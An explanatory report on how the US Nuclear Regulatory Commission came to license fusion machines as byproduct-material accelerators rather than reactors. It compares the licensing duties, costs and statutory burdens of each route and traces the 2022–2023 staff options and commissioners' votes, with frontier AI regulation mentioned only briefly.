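# How the regulatory category chosen for a new technology shapes its safety regime: fusion energy and frontier AI

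## Fusion, fission and the legal categories that competed

A regulatory category is the legal class that lawmakers or regulators put a technology in. It determines which agency oversees the technology, what its makers must prove before they may use or sell it, what they must keep doing afterwards and, in many cases, who pays when it injures someone. Legislators wrote most existing categories with older technologies in mind, so a new technology may fit two of them or none, and someone must decide how to classify it.

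In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) placed fusion energy under its rules for radioactive materials, which already covered particle accelerators, rather than its rules for nuclear reactors. *Staff Requirements* (Clark, 2023) records the decision. Legislators are still deciding whether to treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a product, leave it to the regulators of medicine, transport and other fields, or write laws specifically for it.

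### Splitting atoms and joining them

A fission reactor splits heavy atoms, usually uranium-235. A uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, becomes unstable and breaks into lighter nuclei, releasing heat and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The chain reaction sustains itself when each round of splitting sets off an equal round after it, a condition called criticality. Operators need active control both to hold a reactor at criticality and to shut the reaction down. After shutdown, the fragments are still radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. A core that loses its cooling can melt, so fission plants have emergency systems to remove this decay heat.

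Fusion joins light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones. The nuclei all carry positive charge and repel each other, so the fuel has to be hot enough to become a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. Most designs hold the plasma with magnets, often in a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak; others use lasers to set off short bursts of fusion before the fuel can disperse. Fusion involves no neutron chain reaction, and if air leaks into the vessel or the magnets fail, the plasma cools and the fusion stops without anyone intervening. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Fusion Energy* (2023) that the hard part is keeping the reaction going.

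A fusion machine still makes and holds radioactive material. The commonest fuel is a mixture of deuterium, a stable form of hydrogen, and tritium, a radioactive one. Wurzel (2023), in a presentation on fusion materials and fuel, gives the reaction and its energies:

deuterium + tritium → helium nucleus (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

An MeV is a million electron volts, and an electron volt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. The neutron has no charge, so magnets cannot hold it, and it flies out of the plasma into the surrounding material. If it hits lithium, it can produce fresh tritium, which is how developers plan to "breed" their fuel. Neutrons that hit the machine's steel make some of its atoms radioactive, a process called activation, and the activated material builds up over years of operation. The plasma also wears dust off the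 vessel wall, which can carry both tritium and activation products.

Activated parts give off some decay heat, but the NRC's proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), is based on the expectation that they will not need emergency cooling. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's panel of independent technical advisers, noted in *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022) that which radioactive substances a plant will contain depends on its structural materials and their impurities. Developers have yet to select or even invent many of these materials.

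### The reactor class and its open-ended clause

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the basic US statute on nuclear technology, puts reactors and comparable plants in a class called "utilization facilities". Congress defined this class to include more than reactors. It covers devices that can use special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, the fuels of fission) and devices "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy". In either case, the use must be significant for "the common defense and security" or occur "in such manner as to affect the health and safety of the public". The Commission must also determine by rule that the device belongs in the class.

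Developers do not plan to use special nuclear material in their fusion machines, so fusion's place in this class depends on the phrase "atomic energy", which Congress defined as energy released in "nuclear fission or nuclear transformation". Turning hydrogen into helium is a nuclear transformation in the ordinary sense of the words. The NRC's *Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), a staff draft that the agency's managers and lawyers had not yet reviewed, adopts this reading and cites the Act's legislative history in support.

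The safety clause was even easier to meet. Congress set no minimum radiation dose, number of people affected, or probability of harm. A device only had to be able to affect public health and safety, and almost any machine with a large stock of tritium could. The NRC staff considered fusion less risky than fission but concluded that every commercial design then known had the potential to affect the public. The Commission had used much the same language in 2009, when it asserted jurisdiction over any commercial fusion device that "could affect the health and safety of the public".

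So the statute allowed the NRC to put fusion machines in the same class as reactors, but no NRC rule did so. The agency's regulations limit the class to nuclear reactors, which they define by a self-supporting fission chain reaction, and one accelerator-driven assembly, identified by its docket number. That assembly is not a reactor under the agency's own definition, so its inclusion shows that the Commission can add machines that are not reactors.

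Congress had also counted fusion among "advanced nuclear reactors" in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which required the NRC to have a regulatory framework for them by the end of 2027.

### Reading a fusion machine as an accelerator

Byproduct material, the competing category, is used mostly by hospitals, laboratories and factories. Licences cover uses from portable gauges to panoramic irradiators, which are industrial facilities that typically hold 1 to 5 million curies of cobalt-60 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). The category originally covered radioactive material that comes from making or using special nuclear material. In 2005 Congress added material made radioactive "by use of a particle accelerator" if it is produced for commercial, medical or research use. The NRC's *Requirements for Expanded Definition of Byproduct Material* (2007) added this change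 to the agency's rules. Congress did not define "particle accelerator", so the definition was left to the NRC, which did not explicitly consider fusion when it wrote the rule.

The table applies each phrase of the agency's definition to a cyclotron, the circular accelerator that hospitals use to make medical isotopes, and to a fusion machine that burns deuterium and tritium. The fusion column follows the NRC staff's interpretation.

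| Words of the definition | Cyclotron | Fusion machine |
|---|---|---|
| "capable of accelerating" | Electric fields drive particles to high speed | Heating the plasma makes its particles move faster |
| "electrons, protons, deuterons, or other charged particles" | Usually protons | Electrons and the nuclei of deuterium and tritium |
| "in a vacuum" | An evacuated chamber | An evacuated vessel |
| "discharging the resultant particulate or other radiation into a medium" | A beam strikes a target | Reaction products enter the plasma and the walls |
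| "at energies usually in excess of 1 megaelectron volt" | The beam carries the energy, up to 70 MeV in one commercial model | Most plasma particles fall below 1 MeV; the neutron and the helium nucleus exceed it |

Every phrase of the definition fits, but "accelerating" and the energy threshold fit only if read broadly. A cyclotron's electric fields accelerate its beam past 1 MeV. In a tokamak, heating gives a typical particle about ten thousand electron volts, a hundredth of the threshold, and the fusion reaction supplies the rest. The staff's reading works if "resultant" radiation includes radiation released when the accelerated particles fuse. The words "or other radiation" are also needed, because neutrons have no charge and the machine does not accelerate them.

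In *Perspectives on an Appropriate Regulatory Framework for Fusion*, a presentation to the commissioners on behalf of the fusion company Helion Energy, Desai (2022) went through the same phrases and concluded without hesitation that "all fusion devices satisfy" them. Desai also quoted a more general description from the 2007 rulemaking, of a device that gives subatomic particles kinetic energy "through electromagnetic interactions". Desai's slide leaves out the next sentence, in which accelerators make radioactive material by aiming a beam at a selected target. That description fits a cyclotron much better than a tokamak.

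The NRC's staff were less sure that all fusion designs could count as accelerators. Their April 2021 paper listed this as an open question, and the 2022 draft still warned that some future designs might not qualify. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security's *Definitions* exclude x-ray machines but otherwise count as an accelerator anything that gives off ionizing radiation "as a result of the acceleration of charged particles". Under that wording, which has no vacuum requirement or 1 MeV threshold, the whole argument would instead be about whether a fusion device's radiation results from that acceleration.

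The requirement that someone produce the material *for use* was a further obstacle. Bred tritium meets it because the plant burns the tritium as fuel. An activated steel wall is harder to fit under the requirement because nobody sets out to make one. In response, the staff addressed radioactive material that a plant sells to another licensee but said little about material that becomes waste. According to the 2021 NRC paper, lawyers at Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman had already called the byproduct route "problematic" under the existing definitions and suggested amending the Act.

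Congress did amend it, in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a statute on advanced nuclear energy. The amendment replaced "fusion reactor" with "fusion machine", a device that transforms atomic nuclei "through fusion processes" and directly captures and uses the products. Anything such a machine makes radioactive is now byproduct material, whatever its purpose, while material from other accelerators must still pass the for-use test. In February 2026, the NRC proposed adding "including fusion machines" to its definition of an accelerator, which would make the phrase-by-phrase argument unnecessary. The proposal would also clarify that the existing accelerator guidance does not apply to fusion machines, so they would legally be accelerators but would still need their own guidance. The NRC told Congress in 2026 that it was on track to issue fusion regulations by December 2027.

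### From definition to liability

The choice between these definitions matters because the definition selects the regulator. The regulator's statute and rules set the burden of proof, meaning what an applicant must show and how convincingly, and impose duties before and after the machine starts. The definition also affects liability for harm.

Only the NRC can license a tokamak in Tennessee if the tokamak is classed as a utilization facility, but the state can license it if it is regulated for producing byproduct material. This is because Tennessee is an Agreement State, meaning it has taken over the licensing of such material within its borders from the NRC. Power Magazine reported in February 2026 that Agreement States would license most commercial fusion facilities. Tennessee adopted the first state framework for fusion that June (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to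 set up fusion regulations*, 2026).

The category affects what is regulated as well as who regulates it. The Congressional Research Service says byproduct rules would address the radioactive material in a fusion facility "but not the detailed operation of the facility". A reactor applicant must obtain a construction permit and go through a mandatory hearing, while a materials applicant must show, under the general rule, adequate equipment and facilities and suitable training and experience. The Price-Anderson Act governs how nuclear operators cover the cost of accidents. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* describes its financial requirements as compulsory for utilization facilities and optional for some materials licences.

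The links are not rigid. In 2021 the NRC staff expected the technical basis for judging a fusion plant to be similar under either class, because the hazard analysis would determine the licence requirements in both cases. A regulator with broad powers to attach licence conditions can add requirements to a light category, but it has to decide to do so case by case, whereas the statute imposes many of a reactor's burdens from the start. The staff also proposed a hybrid option, which would have kept the reactor class available for more hazardous fusion designs. They thought this might deal better with differences in radiological hazard between designs.

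### Product-safety, sectoral and bespoke regimes

Outside nuclear law, most technologies fall under one or more of three broad kinds of regime, and proposals for frontier AI draw on all three.

A product-safety regime treats a technology as goods placed on a market. The goods must meet safety requirements, and the maker is liable for defects. The manufacturer of an electric kettle, for example, tests the design against a standard and puts it on sale, usually without asking an agency for permission. If the kettle's wiring is faulty, the authorities can order a recall and an injured buyer can sue.

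Under a sectoral regime, each field's existing regulator oversees the technology's use in that field. Lithium batteries are largely regulated this way. The medical-device regulator reviews the battery in a pacemaker, and the aviation regulator reviews the one in an airliner. Each agency knows its own field well, but none is responsible for batteries in general, and a use that falls between fields may have no specialist regulator.

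A bespoke regime consists of rules written for one technology or for the companies that develop it. Motor vehicles on public roads have one, which includes number plates, driving tests and compulsory insurance. A car is also a product, and its maker is liable for defective brakes under product law, so regimes can overlap. Fission power has a bespoke regime too, in the reactor provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 2024, fusion has had its own name in statute, but it is regulated mostly under the rules for an older legal category.

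## What a reactor licence and a materials licence each require

A hypothetical power plant in an Agreement State would burn deuterium and tritium. It would keep about 5 million curies (roughly half a kilogram) of tritium on site, the low end of the range US developers have given the NRC for their commercial designs. ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in France, is expected to hold up to eight times as much. The hypothetical plant's owner wants to build it, run it for forty years and then dismantle it.

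Today the owner would apply for a materials licence, under Part 30 of the NRC's regulations or the state's equivalent. If the commissioners had put fusion machines in the utilization class in 2023, the owner would have needed a reactor licence instead. The application would have come under Part 53, the licensing rules for advanced reactors that NRC staff were then drafting. The NRC issued Part 53 in March 2026 without covering fusion, as PolicyRisk (2026) notes, so the reactor column below describes what a fission plant faces in late 2026. The materials column includes what the NRC proposed for fusion in February 2026 but has not yet made final.

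| Duty | Reactor licence | Materials licence for a fusion machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | The NRC alone | The state, in 38 Agreement States; the NRC elsewhere |
| Permission to build | Construction permit or combined licence | No construction permit |
| Permission to operate | Operating licence or the same combined licence | Licence to possess, use and produce radioactive material |
| Hearing | Mandatory before construction | At the NRC, only if an affected person asks for one |
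| ACRS review | Yes, though the NRC is narrowing it | Not required |
| Design analysis | Safety case for the whole plant | General description of the machine, with details of radiation safety |
| Accident insurance | Compulsory under the Price-Anderson Act | At the NRC's discretion; the proposed rule adds none |
| Foreign ownership | Restricted by statute | No equivalent restriction |
| Environmental review | Normally a full impact statement | At the NRC, a report from the applicant and usually a shorter assessment; in Agreement States, whatever state law requires |
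| Emergency planning | A plan for every plant | A plan for releases if the offsite dose could exceed 1 rem |
| Security | Defence against sabotage, graded by risk under Part 53 | General duty to secure material, with more for listed substances |
| Waste | Low-level waste rules, plus storage of spent fuel | Low-level waste rules, plus a test for novel waste |
| Decommissioning funds | At least the sum in an NRC table | Depends on the radioactive material left at the end |
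| Inspection | NRC inspectors stationed at the plant | Visits by the NRC or the state |
| Annual NRC fee, 2026 | $5.554 million | No fusion fee yet; $16,700 for the general byproduct class |

### Licensing the plant as a reactor

A developer can apply for a reactor licence in three ways. Under Part 50, the traditional route, the developer gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later (Power Magazine). Part 52 merges the two into a combined licence and also allows the NRC to certify a design or approve a site in advance. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, is an optional alternative to both. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls it less prescriptive than either in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

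Part 53 prescribes less than the older rules, so the applicant has to do more analysis. Many of the older requirements only make sense for water-cooled reactors, and the developer of any other design has to ask for exemptions. Under Part 53 the developer must instead use risk models to show that the design meets performance-based safety criteria, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The owner of the notional plant would have to work out how tritium or activated dust could escape, how often each chain of failures might occur and what dose the neighbours would get. Nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant, so the owner would have few real failure rates to put into the model.

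A mandatory hearing follows, which the Atomic Energy Act requires even if nobody objects to the plant. According to the Federal Register (2026), the NRC's own rules also required the presiding officer to weigh the project's costs and benefits, consider reasonable alternatives and judge whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. The NRC loosened these rules in April 2026.

The ACRS also reviews reactor applications. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that concentrates the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This would help later copies of a licensed reactor, but probably not the notional plant, because a first commercial fusion plant would be highly novel.

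Statute adds two further burdens to a reactor licence. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large power reactor must buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared pool if another operator's reactor has a serious accident. The Atomic Energy Act bars the NRC from licensing a reactor to a company that a foreign corporation or government owns, controls or dominates. The ADVANCE Act relaxed this bar for owners from most OECD countries and India, if the NRC finds no threat to security or public safety. To get a reactor licence, a fusion start-up with a large foreign investor would still have had to submit its ownership structure to the NRC for review.

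NRC officials expect Part 53, a licensing route that opened in April 2026, to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps to halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up nuclear licensing, also sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, but the NRC has left that deadline to a later rule.

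### What a materials application must contain

The proposed fusion rule would add one paragraph to Part 30 listing what an applicant has to send in:

1. an overview of the machine;
2. a summary of how the operating and emergency procedures protect people from radiation;
3. the organisation of the radiation safety staff, with their responsibilities and qualifications;
4. the training that personnel receive on the machine and on radiation protection;
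5. the plan for inspecting and maintaining the machine;
6. the method for keeping an inventory of radioactive material.

The second item contains most of the engineering. It covers, with diagrams, interlocks (devices that cut off the machine or block a door when conditions are unsafe), access controls, shielding and radiation monitors. It also covers procedures for handling and counting radioactive material, and any other system that controls radiation. To get the licence, the applicant must show "adequate training and planning to operate and decommission the fusion machine safely".

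A materials licence covers the radioactive material, not the running of the plant, so a magnet or a heating system matters for licensing only if it affects how safely that material is handled. The owner needs no construction permit and can usually start building at its own commercial risk. But under the existing rules, if the NRC expects a project to affect the environment significantly, starting before the environmental review ends is grounds for refusing the licence.

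The NRC proposes an alternative pathway for designs that lack the interlocks or handling systems the rule assumes. The applicant describes the features relevant to radiation safety that differ from the standard list, explains how they keep the machine safe and supplies anything else NRC staff requested in discussions before the application. Applicants therefore don't have to describe equipment their machines lack, but they can't tell from the rule alone what they will have to submit.

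The NRC could use similar discretion with any design. Part 30 lets the agency demand more information from an applicant and attach any licence conditions it considers necessary, and the proposed rule relies on this authority to deal with unanticipated hazards. If the notional plant turned out to need a second barrier around its tritium store, the NRC could make that a licence condition.

### When the 1 rem threshold applies, and other duties that scale

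Several duties on the materials route grow with the hazard, most clearly emergency planning. An applicant who wants to hold unsealed radioactive material above listed quantities, as the notional plant would, must either show by calculation that a release could give a person offsite no more than 1 rem, or submit an emergency plan for responding to one. Either way, the plant needs procedures for emergencies within its own boundary. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans.

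The two routes are closer on emergency planning than the table suggests. Large reactors have traditionally had an emergency planning zone about ten miles in radius. Since late 2023, NRC rules have allowed operators of small and advanced reactors to limit the zone to the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over four days. If the zone stops at the site fence, the operator has much less offsite planning to do.

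An applicant to the NRC would submit an environmental report on building and operating the machine, unless the project fell into a class the agency had already excluded from environmental review. NRC staff would then normally write an environmental assessment. They would prepare a full environmental impact statement only if they could not reach a finding of no significant impact, or if the Commission told them to.

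Security requirements depend on which radioactive materials a plant holds. The NRC requires extra physical protection for certain quantities of listed materials, but it does not count tritium as "risk-significant", so the notional plant's 5 million curies of tritium would trigger only the general duty to keep material secure and accounted for. Activation products could raise the requirement, which the NRC plans to decide plant by plant.

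The accounting duty, by contrast, is too strict for a fusion plant. A licensee must immediately report a loss of 1 curie or more of tritium if it could expose people outside the controlled area. It must also report any loss above 10 millicuries that it has not traced within 30 days. One curie is one five-millionth of the notional plant's stock. The operator cannot measure all the tritium inside the machine, because it soaks into components, forms in the lithium and burns in the plasma. One Agreement State has already raised the threshold for a licensee who could not measure tritium that precisely, and the NRC has asked the public whether it should do the same nationally.

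The NRC proposes to let fusion plants send their waste to existing low-level waste sites. The tables for classifying such waste date from the early 1980s and omit some of the substances that fusion may produce. A plant would therefore have to show that its waste matches the description of an existing class or send it to a site that has completed an intrusion assessment, a calculation of the dose to someone who later digs into the waste without knowing it is there. The limit for that dose is 0.5 rem a year. The plant would also have to guarantee money for its dismantling under the existing materials rules, which scale the guarantee to the amount of radioactive material.

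### How much of this binds a state

The notional plant's owner would deal with state officials, and a state need not copy everything in the federal rule. The NRC grades each provision by how closely states must follow it. All states must use an essentially identical definition of a fusion machine. For the six application items, a state must adopt the essential objectives but can choose its own wording and require more. States can leave out the alternative pathway and the requirement to show adequate training and planning.

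Agreement States can also choose not to require the environmental report. Several have environmental laws similar to the federal one, and a plant there would have to comply with them. In the others, the environmental review could be less thorough than the table implies.

These choices matter because, in the NRC's central projection, only ten of 147 applications by 2045 go to the NRC itself. Wyoming is an Agreement State, but its agreement covers only uranium milling and certain source material, so a fusion plant there would still need an NRC licence.

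### What each route costs

The NRC expects about one fusion application a year at first and estimates that the applicant will need 600 hours to report the required information. At the agency's rate of $100 an hour for applicants' labour, this comes to $60,000. Designing the shielding and calculating the doses would cost far more, but the owner would have to do much of that work under either category.

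Fees differ more. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the annual fee at $5.554 million for each operating power reactor and $16,700 for a licensee in the general byproduct class, about a 330th as much. The comparison is only a guide, because the NRC will propose fees for fusion after it issues the final rule, and a plant in an Agreement State pays the state. Reactor developers also pay for the hours NRC staff spend on their applications. The standard rate is $337 an hour, but since October 2025 applicants for advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate, now $154. A review that took 10,000 staff hours would cost such an applicant $1.54 million, instead of $3.37 million at the standard rate. In 2026 the NRC also put fixed caps on these charges for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation.

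The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2026) estimates the net benefit of its fusion rule at about $1.38 million over twenty years, in 2023 dollars and with future sums discounted at 7 percent a year. The baseline for this estimate is the existing materials rules, with no changes and no new guidance. Fusion machines therefore need a materials licence in every scenario, and the estimate does not include any saving from regulating fusion as byproduct material instead of as a reactor.

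The benefit comes almost entirely from clearer wording. The NRC estimates that the average applicant would save 484 hours, worth about $48,000, because it would spend less time working out how the old rules apply to a new machine. Discounted and added up, the gains look like this:

| Item | Present value at 7 percent |
|---|---|
| Savings for applicants | $2,027,000 |
| Savings for Agreement States | $177,000 |
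| Savings for the NRC | $34,000 |
| Cost to Agreement States of changing their rules | −$544,000 |
| Cost to the NRC of finishing the rule and guidance | −$314,000 |
| Net benefit | $1,381,000 |

The total depends heavily on how many machines companies build. The projection of 147 is between a low case of five and a high case of 882, which is the number of efficient gas-fired plants that US electric utilities run. The NRC calls any such projection speculative.

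The NRC also assessed a cheaper alternative, in which it would publish guidance and leave the rules unchanged. This option had a higher quantified net benefit than the rule, at $2.03 million. The agency still recommended the rule, arguing that with guidance alone applicants would need more exemptions and special licence conditions, a cost it could not quantify. That argument is reasonable, but the quantified benefits do not support the choice. In its analysis, the NRC also assumed that safety would be the same with or without the rule, since the underlying duties would not change, and stated that its existing regulations "do not pose a barrier to fusion machine development". The agency has thus published no estimate of how much the accelerator category saves a developer compared with the reactor category, or of any safety the public loses as a result.

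### Is the gap narrowing?

The reactor route is getting lighter quickly. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed changes to almost every stage of a reactor's life, in a document of more than 550 pages. The agency said the package could save it and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), which went through 17 of its main provisions. Several would bring a reactor's duties closer to those of a materials licensee:

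- A developer could start building parts of the plant with no significance for safety as soon as the NRC accepted the application for review, without waiting for a permit.
- Some new reactors could set aside less money for decommissioning than the NRC's table requires, on the strength of an estimate for their own design.
- The NRC could accept a site in a more populated area if an assessment of risks and benefits to society justified it.
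- Developers could follow a simpler set of quality assurance rules, and the NRC would stop overseeing some suppliers.

If these provisions had applied to the notional plant, its owner could perhaps have built offices and the turbine hall while the NRC was still reviewing the tritium systems. Other proposals would trim the environmental review. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the NRC wants to exclude more projects from it, set deadlines and page limits, and let applicants prepare the documents. In September the agency proposed a further overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight for both existing plants and new applicants, according to Newsroom America.

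Much of this is still only proposed. The changes already made include Part 53, the looser hearing rules, the fee caps and a rule from October 2026. The NRC says this last rule lets applicants rely on approvals the Departments of Energy and War have already given to demonstration reactors. The comment period for the July licensing package closed on 31 August.

The rules for the materials route may change too. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026) reports that in May the NRC proposed sweeping changes to its rules on byproduct material, also in response to the executive order. The fusion rule is a separate project that began before the order, so the NRC could amend the surrounding rules before anyone has used the fusion rule. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the NRC would also keep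 the legal limits on radiation doses but delete the principle that licensees should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below those limits. The radiation protection rules apply to both reactor and materials licensees, so this would loosen the requirements of both routes without making them more alike.

On balance the gap is narrowing, mainly in how long a licence takes and how closely the requirements fit an unusual design. If the 18-month reviews materialise, a developer would have less reason to fear the reactor category than in 2023. The differences written into statute are harder to close. The NRC can shorten a mandatory hearing, but only Congress can abolish it, hand reactor licensing to a state, waive the insurance requirement or lift the limits on foreign ownership. These statutory differences would remain the main advantages of a materials licence for the owner of the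 notional plant, who answers to state officials and needs neither a mandatory hearing nor Price-Anderson cover.

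## How the US nuclear regulator chose the accelerator category

The NRC's commissioners asserted jurisdiction over commercial fusion devices in July 2009, but the agency wrote no rules for them over the next ten years. According to the NRC staff's 2022 draft, the commissioners had told the staff to wait until commercial deployment became more predictable before spending significant resources on a framework. The staff had already identified two possible approaches, a utilization facility licence or an extension of materials licensing. At a public forum in October 2019 with the Department of Energy and the Fusion Industry Association, the developers' trade body, they also described a hybrid of the two, according to the 2021 NRC paper.

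Congress ended the wait in 2019 by counting fusion among advanced reactors and setting the 2027 deadline. The NRC was already planning Part 53 for advanced reactors and could have included fusion in it. But in October 2020 the commissioners told the staff to develop separate options for fusion. The staff replied a month later that they would do so while drafting Part 53, which left fusion's category undecided as the fission rule went ahead.

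The staff held six public meetings between January 2021 and June 2022, as well as four with state governments, and put two state officials on their working group. They set out the results in September 2022.

### The three options

| Option | What the NRC would do | Main advantage, according to the staff | Main drawbacks, according to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Utilization facility | Put all fusion machines in the reactor class by rule, then adapt Part 53 or write an alternative | Part 53 could suit fusion once adapted | A long rulemaking, and statutory burdens that might not suit fusion's hazards |
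| 2. Byproduct material | License all fusion machines under Part 30, with new guidance and perhaps a short rule | Part 30 scales with the hazard, and states already use it for fusion | Large plants might need special licence conditions, and a second rulemaking might follow |
| 3. Hybrid | Write criteria that send less hazardous designs to Part 30 and more hazardous ones to the reactor class | It covers the full range of possible designs | The criteria would be hard to write, and developers might not know which side they were on |

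The staff had a precedent for the byproduct option in panoramic irradiators. The NRC licensed these industrial facilities case by case from the 1960s, using general rules and guidance, and gave them their own part of the regulations only in 1993, once the technology had matured. Fusion could follow the same path and eventually get its own part.

The staff had considered two versions of the hybrid. One would have put every fusion machine in a single new framework whose requirements grew with the hazard. After talking to stakeholders, they dropped it because they judged it little different from the byproduct option, since Part 30 already allows graded requirements. The version they kept divided fusion machines between two existing legal classes, and a machine that moved from one class to the other would have a different regulator as well as different requirements.

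### The advisers' support for a hybrid

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the draft in October 2022 and backed the hybrid approach. It accepted the byproduct rules in Part 30 for machines with little tritium and little activation, but expected fusion power plants to have hazards more like those of fission reactors. The committee wrote that putting everything in the reactor class could over-regulate many facilities, while the byproduct rules "may be insufficient to drive the design's required depth, breadth, and rigor". It worried that a developer working under lighter rules might never do the analysis needed to show whether the plant was safe. It also predicted that adding safety requirements to Part 30 as machines grew would produce a patchwork resembling the reactor rules. It wanted the staff to start work immediately on the criteria for dividing facilities between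 the two categories.

In their September draft, the NRC staff concluded that every known commercial fusion design had the potential to affect public health and safety, which is the test for the reactor class. But on 8 November they told the commissioners that near-term designs were unlikely to meet that test, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Regulatory Approaches for Fusion Energy Devices* (2022).

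The staff changed their reading of the statute between September and November. In September they treated the possibility of exposing people to radiation as enough to meet the statutory test. In November they set aside radiation from normal operation, because the ordinary dose limits already control it, and considered how much the device itself would contribute to an accident. Because fusion stops by itself and, in their assessment, the device won't melt if it loses cooling, they expected credible accidents involving it to expose the public to low doses even without extensive controls. This reading seems to give less weight to the tritium stored elsewhere on the site, which is usually most of the stock. The staff acknowledged that the statute was flexible enough for the commissioners to decide otherwise.

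### The November briefing

State regulators had the most practical experience. Megan Shober, a nuclear safety specialist for Wisconsin, told the commissioners that the state had licensed a small fusion research device in 2009 and commercial systems since then, including some that used tritium. Shober described Part 30 as "additive", meaning that a regulator starts with a few requirements and adds others, such as an emergency plan, when a licensee crosses a threshold. Under the reactor rules, an applicant starts with all the requirements and has to get exemptions from those that don't fit. But nobody had yet applied to Wisconsin to license a fusion power plant, and Shober would not say that Part 30 would work for every future machine.

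The developers on the panel attacked the hybrid. Desai, for Helion, said the company could not tell investors that it might end up in either of two frameworks. Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a tokamak in Massachusetts, had four objections:

- Some accelerators pose similar hazards, so a line through fusion machines would logically have to run through accelerators too.
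- Power output and tritium stocks are poor measures of danger, which depends on barriers and engineering.
- Writing two sets of rules would spread the regulator's staff too thinly.
- Developers would not know early in a design which side of the line they were on.

Mumgaard illustrated the problem with the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a Princeton machine that ran for years before its tritium experiments in the 1990s. He argued that under a hybrid approach, a different regulator could have taken over the same building for part of its life and then handed it back.

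Seth Hoedl, president of the Post Road Foundation, a community infrastructure non-profit, was more concerned with how the NRC made the choice. Hoedl urged the agency to ask communities around the country what worried them, publish a safety analysis that addressed those worries and perhaps only then choose a framework. Hoedl warned that otherwise even a small accident could convince people that regulators had taken shortcuts.

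NRC chair Christopher Hanson was not yet persuaded by the case for Part 30. On accident analysis, he said, "I still keep coming back to almost a Part-50-type framework", meaning the traditional reactor rules. Commissioner Annie Caputo pressed the staff on whether they knew of any design that Part 30 could not handle. Andrea Veil, who headed the NRC's reactor office, said they had seen none. The staff still wanted criteria ready for later designs, so that they would not be "making it up at the time". Caputo objected that not knowing what future machines would look like "really isn't much of a basis" for a new rule.

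Veil said the staff and the ACRS agreed that some fusion machines might belong in the reactor class but disagreed about the threshold. Under a hybrid framework, the first generation of power plants could be classed as reactors if the ACRS was right, whereas no machine would be for years if the staff were right.

### The staff's recommendation

The NRC staff sent the commissioners their final paper, *Options for Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems*, on 3 January 2023. They recommended the hybrid because it would let them "appropriately license and regulate fusion energy systems based on their potential hazards", as quoted by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. According to *NRC Commissioners vote on regulatory framework for fusion*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the staff wanted to regulate near-term machines under the byproduct rules but left open the possibility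 of classifying a future one as a utilization facility.

So the staff recommended two categories, although they expected all the machines then foreseen to fall into the same one. They wanted the commissioners to decide how to identify a more hazardous design before anyone applied to build one. The drawback they had listed in September remained, because until they finished the criteria no developer could be certain where the boundary between the categories would be.

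### Five votes for the accelerator category

NRC commissioners vote in writing and give their reasons. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2023) shows that all five commissioners chose the byproduct option. Caputo voted on 7 February, Jeff Baran on 8 March, David Wright on 9 March, and Hanson and Bradley Crowell on 31 March.

Caputo published the vote immediately, which Hogan Lovells calls "a rare move", one day before members of Congress in the Fusion Caucus (2023) wrote to the Commission about the options. Caputo called the Part 30 framework "logical, efficient, safe, and consistent with the proposed systems' low level of risk". Publication gave supporters of the byproduct option a public position to endorse while four votes were still to come. On 24 March a committee of state radiation control officials fully endorsed the positions of Caputo and Baran in a letter that the NRC has published.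 According to Hogan Lovells, Baran's vote sheet, like Wright's, provided for a return to the Commission if later designs differed from those the staff had described.

Wright, in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-23-0001*, gave the most explicit test. Wright started from the NRC's efficiency principle, under which regulatory burdens should match the reduction in risk they achieve, and concluded that reactor requirements would achieve little for fusion. This depended on six characteristics, adapted from the staff's paper:

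1. The machine contains no fissionable material, so it cannot reach criticality.
2. If something goes wrong, it stops producing energy and radioactive material without intervention.
3. The structures that hold radioactive material need no active cooling after shutdown to stay intact.
4. A credible accident, or sabotage, would give a person offsite a dose below 1 rem.
5. Fusion cannot sustain itself without active engineered features, such as fuel injection.
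6. The system neither uses nor makes special nuclear material and could not readily be adapted to do so in a way that created a significant proliferation risk.

Wright thought that any machine with all six belonged under the byproduct rules, and that the staff should come back for instructions if they found a design that lacked one of them.

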